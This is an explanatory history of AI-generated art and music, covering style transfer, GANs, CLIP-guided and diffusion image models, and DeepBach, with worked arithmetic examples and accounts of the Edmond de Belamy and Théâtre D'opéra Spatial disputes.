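In the 2015 pictures, a few tables of numbers from a network trained only to name objects were enough to make a photograph look like a van Gogh. Gatys and colleagues suggested that this worked because, to recognise a dog in any light or colour, a network must separate what a thing is from how it looks. They suggested that people may be able to appreciate style for a similar reason.

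Later work weakened the style part of this explanation. The Tübingen team had found that VGG-19 with random weights failed to produce textures, and concluded that learning was crucial. But *Texture Synthesis Using Shallow Convolutional Networks with Random Filters* (2016) reports good textures from a single layer with random weights, provided the layer has many channels. Learning seems to matter more for content. Johnson and colleagues noticed that their generators kept people and a cat's face recognisable while warping the background, probably because the classifier had learned to detect people and animals.

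Style transfer also works with statistics other than the Gram matrix. *Demystifying Neural Style Transfer* (2017) treats the activations at each position as one sample, so that a painting becomes a large collection of samples. Matching Gram matrices is one way to make two such collections alike, and other ways gave different but reasonable pictures. On this account, a painting's "style" is the distribution of its local features.

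Gram matrices capture only part of what people see, even in plain textures. In *Perceptual misalignment of texture representations in convolutional neural networks*, de Paolis, Anselmi and colleagues (2026) used 12 different networks to compute Gram matrices for 5,640 images that people had sorted into 47 kinds, such as "striped" and "blotchy". For each network, a program then grouped the images by how similar their matrices were. The best grouping shared about 2.7 bits of information with the human categories, compared with about 5.5 for a perfect match. Networks that better predicted brain activity and human behaviour in object recognition did no better on textures.

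A painter's style also includes things that no texture statistic measures. Gatys and colleagues list composition and choice of subject alongside brushstrokes, colours and dominant shapes, and doubt that content and style can be fully separated. They point out that an image in the style of *The Starry Night* must contain something like stars, even if the photograph was taken in daytime. They counted a transfer as successful if it looked like the painting and showed the photograph's scene, a criterion they call "neither mathematically precise nor universally agreed upon".

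The Picasso example shows what the program leaves out. In 1910 Picasso was breaking bodies into planes and showing them from several sides at once, a decision about how to depict a person. The program gives the riverfront his facets and muted colours but keeps the camera's single viewpoint. Because it works from one canvas, it cannot tell a painter's lasting habits from the peculiarities of that picture. It also does not represent the reasons for Picasso's choices. In Boden's terms this is combination, the joining of two existing pictures, and any point it has comes from the person who chose them. The painters in the 2015 demonstration were all dead, and disputes over copying living artists came later.

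### The same method on sound

Sound is harder because the Gram matrix of a recording sums over time. Reordering the positions in the worked example would now mean playing the same moments in a different order, which hardly matters for rain or applause but destroys a melody.

Ulyanov and Lebedev applied style transfer to audio at the end of 2016. They turned each recording into a spectrogram, a chart of how strong each frequency is from moment to moment, treated the frequencies as channels, and used a single layer with random weights. In *Audio Style Transfer* (2017), Grinstein and colleagues got better results by starting from the content recording instead of noise and matching only the texture of the other recording. Such methods can transfer timbre and short, repeated patterns, but harmony and musical form depend on the order of events over many seconds. Rewriting a pop song as a fugue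 therefore required a model that had learned how music unfolds in time.

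## 2014–2019: Adversarial networks and the first auctioned AI portrait

Style transfer repaints an existing photograph, usually in the style of a single painting. Many artists of the late 2010s preferred generative adversarial networks (GANs), which learn from thousands of pictures and then make new ones from random numbers. *Generative Adversarial Nets* (Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie et al., 2014) introduced the design a year before DeepDream. In 2018 Christie's sold a blurry portrait made with a GAN for $432,500, and people argued bitterly over who had made it.

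### Two networks and one formula

A GAN is a pair of networks that train together. The generator turns a list of random numbers, z, into an image, G(z). The discriminator takes any image, x, and outputs D(x), an estimate of the probability that x came from the training set. Goodfellow and colleagues compare the generator to counterfeiters and the discriminator to the police. One formula sets the goals of both:

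min_G max_D V = E[log D(x)] + E[log(1 − D(G(z)))]

E is an average over training images in the first term and generated images in the second. Training the discriminator raises V, which reaches its maximum of zero when every training image scores 1 and every generated image scores 0. Training the generator lowers V by raising the scores of generated images.

Each round of training has two steps.

1. Take a batch of training images and a batch of generated ones, and adjust the discriminator's weights by gradient ascent on V.
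2. Generate a fresh batch, and adjust the generator's weights by gradient descent on V, with the discriminator held still.

Suppose each batch contains one image, and the discriminator scores the real one 0.8 and the generated one 0.3. Then V = log 0.8 + log 0.7 = −0.58. Updating the discriminator might move the scores to 0.9 and 0.2, which raises V to −0.33. Updating the generator might then raise the generated image's score from 0.2 to 0.5, which lowers V to −0.80.

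The generator never receives a training image. It learns only from the discriminator's gradient, which shows how each pixel should change to make the picture look more real. The gradient changes the generator's weights, as in one-pass style transfer, but the discriminator also keeps learning, unlike the fixed classifier in style transfer.

Early in training, the discriminator confidently rejects nearly every generated image, and the generator's gradient almost vanishes. Goodfellow and colleagues therefore trained the generator to maximise log D(G(z)) instead of minimising log(1 − D(G(z))). When the discriminator gives an image a score of 0.01, this makes the gradient 99 times as strong without changing the end point of the game.

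### Mode collapse

A generator can also do well by producing very little variety. Suppose a training set has equal numbers of red and yellow tulips, and the discriminator currently scores red ones 0.6 and yellow ones 0.5. The generator lowers V fastest by making only red tulips. The discriminator then learns that red tulips are usually fake and lowers their score, so the generator switches to yellow.

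This is mode collapse, which the 2014 paper calls "the Helvetica scenario". Goodfellow's *NIPS 2016 Tutorial* (2017) describes a toy experiment by Metz and colleagues in which a GAN was trained on clusters of points on a plane. It produced one cluster at a time and kept cycling between them. According to the tutorial, complete collapse is rare in practice, but partial collapse is common. A batch of images may share the same colours, or show one dog from several angles.

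One remedy lets the discriminator compare each image with others in its batch, so it can detect near-duplicates. It worked well enough that other faults became noticeable, such as animals with the wrong number of body parts and a cow that stood on both four legs and two.

### Why a perfect generator can only imitate

Goodfellow and colleagues also worked out what would happen if both networks played perfectly. For a given generator, the best possible discriminator outputs

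D(x) = p_data(x) / (p_data(x) + p_g(x))

where p_data(x) is how probable the image is in the training distribution and p_g(x) how probable it is as an output of the generator. If some kind of picture is three times as common in the first as in the second, it scores 3/4, and the generator gains by making more of it. The gains run out only when the two distributions are identical. Every image then scores 1/2, and V equals −log 4, about −1.39.

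The proof shows what GAN training aims at, but it does not describe any real GAN, because it assumes networks of unlimited capacity and a discriminator that always reaches its best response. Elgammal, Liu and colleagues (2017) point out in *CAN* that a generator with access to the training set could fool the discriminator simply by outputting existing paintings. They think training on style labels would not help much. It might produce Impressionist pictures on request, but they argue that no creative artist today would paint in that style except ironically.

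Franceschelli and Musolesi similarly conclude that, in Boden's terms, the objective itself makes GANs exploratory. But because the generator learns a style indirectly, without seeing examples, they allow that in rare cases it may end up with a different conceptual space from the original, which would count as transformational.

### A reward for being hard to classify

Elgammal and colleagues tried to correct the generator's objective using the psychologist Colin Martindale's theory of why art changes. In Martindale's account, audiences get used to what they have seen, so artists have to keep making their work more stimulating, but too much novelty puts people off. Artists therefore change their work only as much as they need to keep audiences interested. The team gave the generator the two goals of making pictures that pass as art and that nobody can assign to a particular style.

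In their Creative Adversarial Network, or CAN, the discriminator has two outputs for each image. One, D_r, is the probability that the image is real art. The other is a list of probabilities p₁ to p_K, one for each of K styles. The discriminator learns both from labelled paintings. The generator's weights then change to reduce this loss:

L = log(1 − D_r) − Σₖ [ (1/K) log pₖ + (1 − 1/K) log(1 − pₖ) ]

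The first term is the ordinary GAN objective. The second is smallest when the classifier gives every style the same probability. With only two styles, an image that the classifier splits 50–50 adds 1.39 to the loss, a 90–10 split adds 2.41, and a 99–1 split adds 4.62. The second term has no upper limit, so a picture that obviously belongs to one style greatly increases the loss.

The training set was 75,753 images from WikiArt, an online collection, in 25 styles from the Renaissance to Pop Art. It included 13,060 Impressionist pictures but only 98 of Action Painting. The generator turned each set of 100 random numbers into a picture of 256 by 256 pixels.

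Nearly all the results were abstract. To check that this was not a failure to draw, the team trained a version whose discriminator still learned styles but whose generator had no reward for ambiguity. It produced rough but recognisable portraits, landscapes and religious scenes. Elgammal suggested in Christie's *Obvious and the interface between art and artificial intelligence* that the algorithm had grasped the direction of art history, from figures towards abstraction. That seems too generous, because the style labels used in training had no dates or order. Pictures without a subject may just be harder to classify by style.

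### Testing it on people

The team ran an early blind test to see whether the pictures passed as human work. The human art was two sets of 25: paintings by Abstract Expressionists, many of them famous, and works shown at the 2016 Art Basel fair. The machine art was 125 CAN images and a set from DCGAN, an ordinary convolutional GAN. People recruited through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a site for small paid tasks, saw one image at a time and said whether an artist or a computer had made it. Each image got ten answers.

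In the first experiment, participants began by judging whether an artist or a computer had made the image. In the second, they answered that question last, after rating how likeable, novel, surprising, ambiguous and complex the image was. The ordinary GAN's pictures were also larger in the second experiment, at 256 pixels wide instead of 64.

| Set | Judged human, first experiment | Judged human, second experiment |
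|---|---|---|
| Abstract Expressionists | 85% | 85% |
| CAN | 53% | 75% |
| Art Basel 2016 | 41% | 48% |
| Ordinary GAN | 35% | 65% |

People took the CAN pictures for human work more often than the art from Art Basel. In a third experiment, 21 people rated how intentional, structured, communicative and inspiring each image seemed. The team had expected the human artists' work to score higher, but CAN's images scored highest on all four. Their average for intentionality was 3.3 out of 5, compared with 2.8 for the Abstract Expressionist works and 2.5 for those from Art Basel.

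These results are weaker than they look. Only 18 people took part in the first experiment, each judging about 150 images on average, so a few people's habits could have affected every percentage. The team had also removed Art Basel works with clear figures or obvious brush strokes, which would have been the best evidence that a person made them. This left the art that looked most like CAN's. Some of the remaining works, meant to represent the frontier of painting, dated from the 1950s and 1960s. Moving one question to the end raised CAN's share by 22 points. CAN's lead over the ordinary GAN shrank from 18 points to 10 once both made pictures of the same size, which suggests that resolution explained part of the first gap.

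Elgammal and colleagues concede that a system that copied human art perfectly would do even better on this question. Their fourth experiment came closer to measuring what the ambiguity reward added. Art history students looked at pairs of pictures, one from CAN and one from the version without the reward. They picked CAN's as more novel 59% of the time and as more appealing 60% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. The paper does not report how many students took part.

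So the extra term probably had a small effect. An image that fits none of the 25 labels might be a new style or a muddle of several old ones, and the classifier cannot tell which. The team also left open why people preferred CAN's images to work from Art Basel. They wondered whether most viewers prefer older styles, in which case the result would count against CAN's novelty. Researchers have since tried other ways of getting generators to produce unusual output.

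### Edmond de Belamy

The GAN picture that became famous, *Edmond de Belamy*, was made by imitating older portraits. Obvious, a collective of three friends in Paris (Hugo Caselles-Dupré, Pierre Fautrel and Gauthier Vernier), trained a GAN on 15,000 portraits from the fourteenth to the twentieth century, then named the results and arranged them in an invented family tree. The surname Belamy is a pun on Goodfellow, from the French *bel ami* ("good friend"). The picture shows a stout man in a dark coat with a smudged face. It was an inkjet print on canvas in a gilt frame, with part of the GAN formula in place of a signature.

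Caselles-Dupré told Jason Bailey, in *The AI Art at Christie's Is Not What You Think* (2018), that several Paris galleries had laughed at the group before one collector bought a portrait. He said Christie's then noticed their work on SuperRare, an online art market, and approached them. The auction house estimated the print at $7,000 to $10,000. It sold in New York on 25 October 2018 for more than 40 times the high estimate, as Hyperallergic's *Christie's Sells "AI-Generated" Art for $432,500* reported.

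Christie's said the portrait was "not the product of a human mind", and the group's own slogan had been "creativity isn't only for humans". Caselles-Dupré told Bailey that this was "clumsy communication" from a time when nobody was listening. Robbie Barrat, a 19-year-old American artist, said that people in such a project choose the training set, design the network, train it and pick from its outputs.

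Barrat had a particular reason to care, because the group had started from his code. He had posted a modified DCGAN that made pictures 128 pixels wide, a script for collecting WikiArt pictures by genre, and trained networks ready to download on the code-sharing site GitHub. Obvious used the script and, as Caselles-Dupré admitted, changed only a small part of the code, though he insisted that getting it to work took a lot of effort. Mario Klingemann put Barrat's share at "probably 90%" of the work, according to Fortune (2018). Tom White, an artist in New Zealand, ran Barrat's code unchanged and got portraits that looked very similar, though he could not prove where Edmond came from.

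Obvious told the Daily Dot that Barrat had approved the use of his code, and that they had credited him as soon as he asked, in April. Barrat said he had no idea what they were doing with it. On a copy of his GitHub page, he asks users to give credit and not to sell pictures from the downloadable networks, but it's unclear when he added that request. Since he had released the code under an open-source licence, Fortune thought a legal claim to the money was unlikely. Barrat told Bailey that the credit did not bother him much, but he minded that an "uninspired low-res GAN generation" got the publicity while better artists did not.

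Obvious's contribution had little to do with the network. Caselles-Dupré guessed that their innovation was presentation, in the form of a physical, signed portrait that anyone could understand. Klingemann wondered why they had not called it a readymade, after Marcel Duchamp's signed urinal. The London Review of Books' *Fool the Discriminator* objected that Duchamp meant to provoke, while Obvious seemed not to. A critic in The Art Newspaper found the work strikingly conservative. The Christie's specialist who organised the sale more or less agreed, cheerfully calling it exactly the kind of art the house had sold for 250 years.

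That is roughly what one would expect from the GAN objective. The blurred face and patches of bare canvas that make Edmond look modern are mostly places where the imitation fell short. Caselles-Dupré said the distortion arose because the discriminator was still easier to fool than a human eye.

### How wording shifts the credit

Epstein, Levine and colleagues (2020) note in *Who Gets Credit for AI-Generated Art?* that Obvious received the whole price, while Barrat and the researchers behind the GAN got nothing. The team suspected that describing AI as autonomous affects whom people think deserves credit, and tested this with invented stories about how an AI artwork was made. One version described the AI as a tool used by an artist, and the other described it as an artist. Participants rated everyone's responsibility and divided up about $400,000, which was prize money in some stories and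 a fine for breaching copyright in others.

The "artist" wording moved responsibility away from the artist who had trained the AI and toward the AI itself and the person who had written the learning algorithm. With either wording, the people whose pictures made up the training set ranked last. These were judgements about a short story, not a real sale, but they suggest that the Christie's publicity, besides exaggerating, may have changed who seemed to deserve the money.

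The law has not settled who counts as the author of such works. Moruzzi (2026) argues in *AI and the Responsibility-Bearing Status of Authorship* that copyright already treats an author as someone who intends a work, guides its making and expresses something through it. On this view, a person can be the author of an AI-assisted work, but some outputs have no author. *Edmond de Belamy* seems to be a borderline case, since Obvious chose the training portraits, the frame and the final face but had little control over how that face looked.

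### Training sets as material

Other artists of the period got more out of GANs by changing the training set or using the network's mistakes. Barrat trained a network on classical nudes, and it produced fleshy, melting figures. He told Thompson, in *The Artist, The Curator, and the Neural Net*, that he preferred these to his landscapes because they looked nothing like the training images, and he called them a "misinterpretation" by the network. He also trained a network on landscapes, then on abstract paintings for half a pass, and got abstract landscapes. The GAN was still only imitating its training images, but Barrat had changed them partway through training.

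Helena Sarin trained networks on her own hand-drawn sketches. Klingemann fed the output of one network into the next. Vincent (2019) describes how Klingemann made the endless flow of images part of the work, whereas Obvious had selected a single image.

Anna Ridler made her own training set. During three months in the Netherlands, she bought tulips at flower markets, photographed about ten thousand of them and labelled the prints by hand. Ridler explains in *Myriad (Tulips)* that she exhibited the photographs as a work in their own right to show the labour that usually goes unseen in datasets. Her set was not much smaller than the one Obvious used, but she had chosen and made every picture in it.

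She then trained GANs on the photographs to make *Mosaic Virus*, which compares the Dutch tulip mania of the 1630s with the booms and busts of AI research. In her notes on *Mosaic Virus 2018*, Ridler treats mode collapse as part of the work's meaning. The network seems to get better and better at tulips, and then the pictures suddenly fall apart. The Victoria and Albert Museum now holds some of the prints and describes them as "a handmade dataset" in its record *Selected photographs from 'Myriad (Tulips)'*.

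## 2021–2026: Making images from text

An artist who used a GAN had little control over what any one picture showed. From 2021, people could describe the picture they wanted in a sentence. The first popular method worked much like DeepDream, changing a picture step by step to raise the score a fixed network gave it.

### CLIP and the first prompts

The score came from CLIP, which OpenAI released on 5 January 2021. CLIP is a pair of networks that learned from hundreds of millions of captioned pictures. One turns a picture into a list of numbers, and the other turns a sentence into a list of the same length. Training brought the two lists closer together when the caption belonged to the picture and pushed them apart when it did not.

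A program scores how well a picture matches a sentence by computing the cosine of the angle between their lists of numbers. Once each list is scaled so that the squares of its entries add up to 1, the program can do this by multiplying matching entries and adding the products. If "a sunset" has the list (0.6, 0.8), a picture with the list (1, 0) scores 0.6, and one with (0.8, 0.6) scores 0.96.

OpenAI built CLIP to match captions to pictures. It announced CLIP alongside DALL-E, a model that generates pictures from text, but did not release DALL-E's weights. According to ML Berkeley's *Alien Dreams*, a history of the scene written while it was forming, artists and programmers found within a day that CLIP could steer image generators they already had. Within weeks, Ryan Murdock published the Big Sleep, which combined CLIP with an image generator called BigGAN and was named partly after DeepDream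 and partly after a film noir. In April, Murdock and Katherine Crowson began using a newer generator instead, VQGAN, which assembles each picture from a learned set of small visual pieces.

Crowson, Biderman and colleagues (2022), in *VQGAN-CLIP*, describe the procedure.

1. Start with a random latent code and let the GAN turn it into a picture.
2. Make many altered copies of the picture by cropping, flipping, tilting and recolouring it and adding noise.
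3. Score every copy against the prompt with CLIP and average the scores.
4. Compute the gradient of that average with respect to the latent code, and change the code so that the score rises.
5. Turn the new code into a picture and return to the second step, 400 times in all.

To edit an existing picture, the program starts from that picture's code instead of a random one.

The program averages over the copies because the gradient from a single picture is noisy. A sunset is still a sunset when flipped or slightly cropped, so averaging favours changes that make the whole picture more like a sunset. The GAN adds a second restraint, because a latent code can only produce pictures the GAN can draw. If the program could set each pixel freely, it might reach a high score with meaningless speckle.

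The method behind Google's dumbbell pictures could only generate images of categories that the classifier had learned. CLIP accepts any sentence, so people typed in lines of poetry, painters' names and phrases such as "when the wind blows".

The results rarely looked like photographs. ML Berkeley describes the Big Sleep's pictures as strange and painterly, and VQGAN's as more like sculpture. Right Click Save's *CLIP Art and the New Aesthetics of AI* describes a "busy, dream-like slickness" in them that earlier GAN images lacked. The procedure probably explains some of this look, since CLIP's score rises when elements matching the sentence appear anywhere in the picture, and no step checks whether they form a single scene.

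Users soon learned to change the look of their pictures with a few extra words. Adding "unreal engine", the name of software for building video games, made pictures sharper and more realistic, presumably because CLIP had learned from game images with that phrase in their captions. Crowson and colleagues noticed that people who wanted a better result usually reworded the prompt rather than changing the program. Some users stopped the program partway, edited the unfinished picture by hand and restarted from there.

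The team also asked people to rate how well pictures matched 12 prompts. VQGAN-CLIP averaged 4.6 out of 5, compared with 3.3 for the best rival, even though the team showed the best of five pictures from each rival and only one of its own. But the team had chosen the prompts, and the rivals were small public versions of DALL-E and GLIDE, another OpenAI generator, because OpenAI had refused access to the full models. VQGAN-CLIP was also much slower, taking 188 seconds per picture compared with about 10 for the small GLIDE on the same graphics processor. GLIDE was a diffusion model, a type that soon displaced CLIP-steered GANs.

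### Adding noise and learning to remove it

A diffusion model learns to repair pictures that its makers have deliberately spoiled. *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models* (2020), by Ho, Jain and Abbeel, set the pattern that Stable Diffusion and many other image models followed. In each round of training, the program takes a picture x from the training set, generates some random static, ε, and mixes the two:

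z = αx + σε, where α² + σ² = 1

When σ is close to 0, z is almost the original picture, and when σ is close to 1, z is almost pure static. The network receives z and the noise level σ, and outputs ε̂, its estimate of the static. The error is the squared difference between ε and ε̂, summed over the pixels. Gradient descent adjusts the weights to reduce this error over many pictures and all noise levels.

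A single pixel is enough to follow the arithmetic. Let its brightness be 0.5 on a scale from −1 to 1, let the static at that spot be −1, and let α = 0.8 and σ = 0.6. The noisy pixel is 0.8 × 0.5 − 0.6 × 1 = −0.2. If the network estimates the static as −0.9, the squared error is 0.01. Running the mixing formula backwards then gives an estimate of the original pixel:

x̂ = (z − σε̂) / α = (−0.2 + 0.54) / 0.8 = 0.425

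The network's guess is close to the true value of 0.5. It could not guess this well from the noisy pixel alone, so it also uses the surrounding pixels. To tell static from fur or brick, the network has to capture in its weights what fur and brick usually look like.

*Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance* (Ho and Salimans, 2022) explains that reversing the sign of the estimated noise and dividing by σ gives approximately the score function, the direction in which the noisy image should move to become more probable. From 2023, researchers studied why this process produces new pictures instead of reproducing the training set.

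To make a picture, the program starts from pure static. The network estimates the noise in it, and the program uses that to estimate a clean picture. This first estimate is a blur, because pure static is compatible with almost any picture, and the guess with the smallest average error is an average of them all. The program therefore mixes the estimate with slightly less noise than before and runs the network on the result, which gives a better estimate.

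In the simplest version, the pixel from the example might move to a level where α = 0.96 and σ = 0.28. It would become 0.96 × 0.425 + 0.28 × (−0.9) = 0.156, up from −0.2. Other versions add a little fresh static at each step. The early steps set the layout, and later steps fill in detail. Starting from different static gives a different picture, even with the same prompt.

Training a diffusion model is steadier than training a GAN, because there is no opposing network and every example has a fixed right answer. Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues (2021), in *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models*, credit diffusion models with avoiding mode collapse. Diffusion models are slower, however, since a GAN makes a picture in one pass and the diffusion models they discuss needed 25 to 1,000. Generating 50,000 pictures took about five days on a single high-end graphics processor,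 or almost nine seconds each. Training the strongest models took 150 to 1,000 processor-days.

### Stable Diffusion and the compressed picture

Rombach and colleagues reduced this computation by running the diffusion process in a latent space. Most of the data in a digital photograph records detail too fine for people to notice, yet a network that works on pixels has to process all of it at every step. The team first trained an autoencoder to compress pictures and restore them with little visible loss. They kept the restored pictures sharp with two older techniques, comparing activations as in one-pass style transfer and using a discriminator as in a GAN. The diffusion model then learned to remove noise from the compressed codes, and the decoder had to run only once, at the end.

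The best-known result was Stable Diffusion, which came from the same group at LMU Munich. According to Hugging Face's *The Stable Diffusion Guide*, the group released it publicly at the end of August 2022 with two companies, Stability AI and Runway. A 512-by-512-pixel colour picture consists of 786,432 numbers. Stable Diffusion Art's *How does Stable Diffusion work?* gives the latent space as 48 times smaller, or 16,384 numbers. The model could therefore run on a good home computer, and anyone could download and modify it.

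The prompt enters the denoising network through cross-attention. A text network (in the first Stable Diffusion, the text half of CLIP) turns the prompt into roughly one list of numbers per word. Each position in the picture then gets a score for each word. The program converts the scores into shares that add up to 1, and the position takes in information from the words in those proportions. If a position scores 0 for "watercolour" and 2 for "otter", the shares are 1/(1 + e²) and e²/(1 + e²), or 12% and 88%, so what appears there will depend mostly on "otter".

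### Guidance

With cross-attention alone, a diffusion model tends to follow its prompt loosely. Ho and Salimans found a simple way to strengthen the effect. During training they deleted the description of a randomly chosen 10 or 20% of the pictures, so the same network learned to estimate noise both with a description and without one. When making a picture, the program runs the network both ways at every step and combines the two estimates:

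output = unconditional + w × (conditional − unconditional)

Suppose one number in the estimate is 0.2 without the prompt and 0.5 with it. At w = 1, the output is 0.5, the ordinary estimate with the prompt. Calvin University's *Stable Diffusion Deep Dive* makes a watercolour of an otter with w = 7.5, a setting at which the same number becomes 0.2 + 7.5 × 0.3 = 2.45. Guidance exaggerates the difference the prompt makes, somewhat as DeepDream exaggerates whatever a layer already detects. Ho and Salimans noticed that strongly guided pictures have oversaturated colours.

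The exaggeration reduces variety. In theory, guidance multiplies the probability of each picture by p^(w−1), where p is the probability a classifier would give that the picture matches the prompt. Suppose a model has learned two equally common kinds of beagle photograph, and a classifier gives the label "beagle" a probability of 0.9 for close-ups of the face and 0.3 for distant dogs in long grass. At w = 1 they remain equally common. At w = 7.5 the close-ups become 3^6.5, or about 1,260, times as common as the distant dogs. Real models follow this rule only approximately, but the distant dogs would almost disappear. Guidance favours the pictures that are easiest to classify, whereas the training of the Creative Adversarial Network in 2017 rewarded ones that were hard to classify.

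Ho and Salimans measured the trade-off by generating 50,000 pictures of ImageNet categories at each of many settings and calculating two standard scores. The Inception score is high when a classifier recognises the pictures confidently. The Fréchet inception distance (FID) compares the whole set with real photographs. A lower FID is better, and missing variety raises it. The table gives some of their results for pictures 128 pixels wide, with w converted to the formula above (their own w is lower by one).

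| w | Inception score | FID |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 82 | 7.3 |
| 1.3 | 158 | 2.4 |
| 2 | 298 | 7.9 |
| 5 | 421 | 21.5 |

A little guidance improved both scores. More guidance made individual pictures easier to recognise but the set as a whole less like real photographs. *Initialization is Half the Battle* (2026) reports a similar drawback in a text-to-image model, where raising the guidance of Stable Diffusion 1.4 from 3.5 to 7.5 reduced the paper's measures of diversity. In a simple test with points on a plane, *Diffusion Models without Classifier-free Guidance* (2025) found that guidance removed stray points but crowded the rest into the centre.

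People probably put up with this loss of variety because they look at one picture at a time. They would notice if the otter they asked for were missing, but a single picture can't show them which kinds of otter picture the model has stopped making. Ho and Salimans warned that the loss could do harm where the training set already has few examples of something.

### 624 attempts in Colorado

In 2022 *Théâtre D'opéra Spatial*, a picture of robed figures in a vast hall with a bright round opening, won a digital art prize at the Colorado State Fair. Jason Allen made it with Midjourney, a commercial text-to-image service. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Second Request for Reconsideration for Refusal to Register Théâtre D'opéra Spatial* (2023), a letter turning down his application for copyright, gives the fullest account of how he worked.

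Allen told the Office that he had entered prompts and revisions at least 624 times. His prompt began with a description of the subject and a second description for Midjourney to combine with it. He then added terms for genre, tone, realism, colour, composition and period, and phrasing that he had found made pictures "pop". He kept the exact wording secret. After generating hundreds of pictures, he chose one "acceptable" panel from a set of four.

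He then used Photoshop to remove a crack in the floor, a deformed tower and dark marks on the city and the sky, and enlarged the picture with another AI program. In a later lawsuit, he said he had spent more than 110 hours on the prompt, according to the magazine BluPrint.

These figures come from Allen, who had a reason to stress his effort because he was claiming authorship. If they are accurate, they suggest that he had a fairly definite idea of what he wanted, since he rejected hundreds of pictures. They also show how weakly his words controlled the result, since a generator that followed instructions closely would not have needed 624 attempts. The Office likewise saw weak control, reasoning that Midjourney does not treat a prompt as specific instructions, though it accepted that writing prompts can involve creativity. Allen sued, and Reed Smith (2025), a law firm, describes the case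 as a test of whether prompting counts as authorship.

Allen contributed more to his image than Obvious had to the face of *Edmond de Belamy*. Obvious could only choose from the faces its GAN produced, while Allen could name a subject, combine two ideas, look at the result and revise. Midjourney determined everything the prompt left open, including the poses, the architecture and the lighting. In Boden's terms, Allen was exploring, and he judged which combinations were worth keeping.

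### Pictures from chat models

The next generation of systems made it easier to revise a picture instead of starting again. OpenAI's ChatGPT had at first produced pictures by sending a written prompt to DALL-E 3, a separate diffusion model. In March 2025 OpenAI built image generation into GPT-4o, the same model that handled the conversation. OpenAI described the method as autoregressive, meaning that the model produces a picture piece by piece, predicting each piece from everything before it, as chat models do with words. Work on VQGAN had already shown that a limited set of visual pieces could represent almost any picture.

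The model bases each new picture on the user's earlier messages, any photographs the user has uploaded and the pictures it has already made, so a user can ask for the same woman on a bicycle without describing her again. Google released a similar model, nicknamed Nano Banana, in August 2025. Google DeepMind's *Nano Banana* describes the current versions as image generation and editing models built on Gemini, Google's general-purpose model.

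OpenAI's *Introducing Images 2.6* (2026), published on 4 November, presents the image model now in ChatGPT. The model keeps characters, products and brand details consistent over several rounds of editing, and can animate a picture into a short loop. The faster of its two versions for developers makes a low-quality picture in as little as six seconds. People create 4 billion images a week with OpenAI's tools. By early 2022, the websites that offered VQGAN-CLIP had recorded about 10 million uses in total, and OpenAI's users now make that many pictures in about 25 minutes.

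The first Stable Diffusion usually turned words inside a picture into nonsense, but late-2026 systems can put readable text on a poster or label. In *Google Pics gets Nano Banana 2.1 for sharper text*, Gangwar (2026) reports that the new version, which Google added to its picture editor in November, produces cleaner text and more precise edits.

Nano Banana 3 followed on 8 December. *Google launches Nano Banana 3 with precise image editing, transparent backgrounds* (Keverenge, 2026) lists additions including editable layers, finer control of colours and fonts, and up to ten pictures at once. Google's announcement, *Nano Banana 3 brings precise creative control to your images* (Alessio and Segaran, 2026), emphasises consistent characters and edits that persist through later rounds of editing.

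Allen removed the crack in the floor by hand in Photoshop, but a user of these systems can save time by typing a request for the same repair. Allen could influence a picture mainly by rewording the prompt and generating another, whereas a user can now keep a nearly right picture and correct it piece by piece. Users can therefore decide more of the final details themselves, if they notice what is wrong and know what would be better.

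When a user asks for a small change to a picture, AI editors still sometimes alter other parts of it, which Keverenge calls one of the biggest frustrations of AI image editing. This probably happens because a model that generates the whole picture again has to reproduce everything the user wanted to keep, and does so imperfectly. Gangwar reports that Nano Banana 2.1 made fewer unrequested changes. The layers in Nano Banana 3 should help further, because an edit to one layer can leave the others unchanged.

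## 2016–2026: Making music, from predicted notes to whole songs

Stable Diffusion brought text-to-image generation to home computers in August 2022. Programs that generate a whole song from text, with singing and a full band, took longer. Suno's version 3 and the first version of Udio both came out in the spring of 2024. Much of the delay came from the amount of data in a recording and the difficulty of keeping a song coherent over its full length.

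### Notes or sound

A program can store music as notes or as sound. Notes are stored as a list, much like a score, that gives each note's pitch, start time, length and instrument. Sound is stored as a series of air-pressure measurements called samples, and a CD has 44,100 a second for each channel. *Jukebox* (Dhariwal, Jun and colleagues, 2020) puts a four-minute recording at about 10 million numbers, compared with 3 million for a colour picture 1,024 pixels square.

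Notes are far easier for a model to learn from than recorded sound, but they leave out the singer's voice and the sound of the room, and a person or another program still has to play them. A model of sound has to produce all of that at once. One vibration of a 55-hertz bass note lasts about 800 samples, and a chorus that returns after a minute comes 2.6 million samples later.

### DeepBach fills in a chorale

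The early successes were with notes. Bach's chorales are hymn settings, about a minute long, in which he gave a well-known tune to the soprano and wrote the alto, tenor and bass parts. In 1988 Kemal Ebcioğlu programmed some 300 rules for harmonizing tunes this way, and admitted that the results only occasionally sounded like Bach. For *DeepBach*, Hadjeres, Pachet and Nielsen (2016) trained neural networks on chorales instead of writing rules of harmony. They started with 352 chorales and transposed them into other keys to get 2,503 in all.

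DeepBach treats a chorale as a grid with one row for each voice and one column for each sixteenth note. Each cell holds either a pitch or a symbol that prolongs the previous note. The program doesn't fill the grid from left to right.

1. Fill the grid with random notes from each voice's range.
2. Pick one cell at random.
3. Estimate how probable each note is there, given the notes in all four voices up to four beats before and after.
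4. Draw a new note according to those probabilities.
5. Return to the second step, many times over.

The symbol for prolonging a note lets the program change a long note's pitch by changing only its first cell. A two-beat note fills eight cells. If each cell repeated the pitch, changing the note would take eight separate redraws, and the first would put a wrong-sounding blip in the middle of the note, so the program would almost never get through all eight.

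A user can fix any cell, and so can keep a melody and have the program harmonise it, or have it write one new bar. The team built this into the music editor MuseScore.

In a test of DeepBach, 1,272 people listened to 12-second extracts of chorales and voted "Bach" or "computer". The extracts came from 50 chorale melodies held back from training, harmonised by DeepBach, by two simpler models and by Bach himself, and all were played with the same organ sound. About half the votes on DeepBach's extracts were for Bach. More than half of its extracts got a majority for Bach, compared with a third for the better of the simpler models. People with more musical training told Bach and the computer apart more accurately.

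That is a good result, but the test conditions favoured DeepBach. Every extract kept the original hymn tune, so DeepBach had supplied only the lower voices, and 12 seconds is too short to judge a piece's overall shape. Hadjeres and colleagues also note that chorales have no clear long-term dependencies, which is why the model needed to see only four beats in either direction. They still found mistakes that a harmony teacher would mark, such as parallel octaves.

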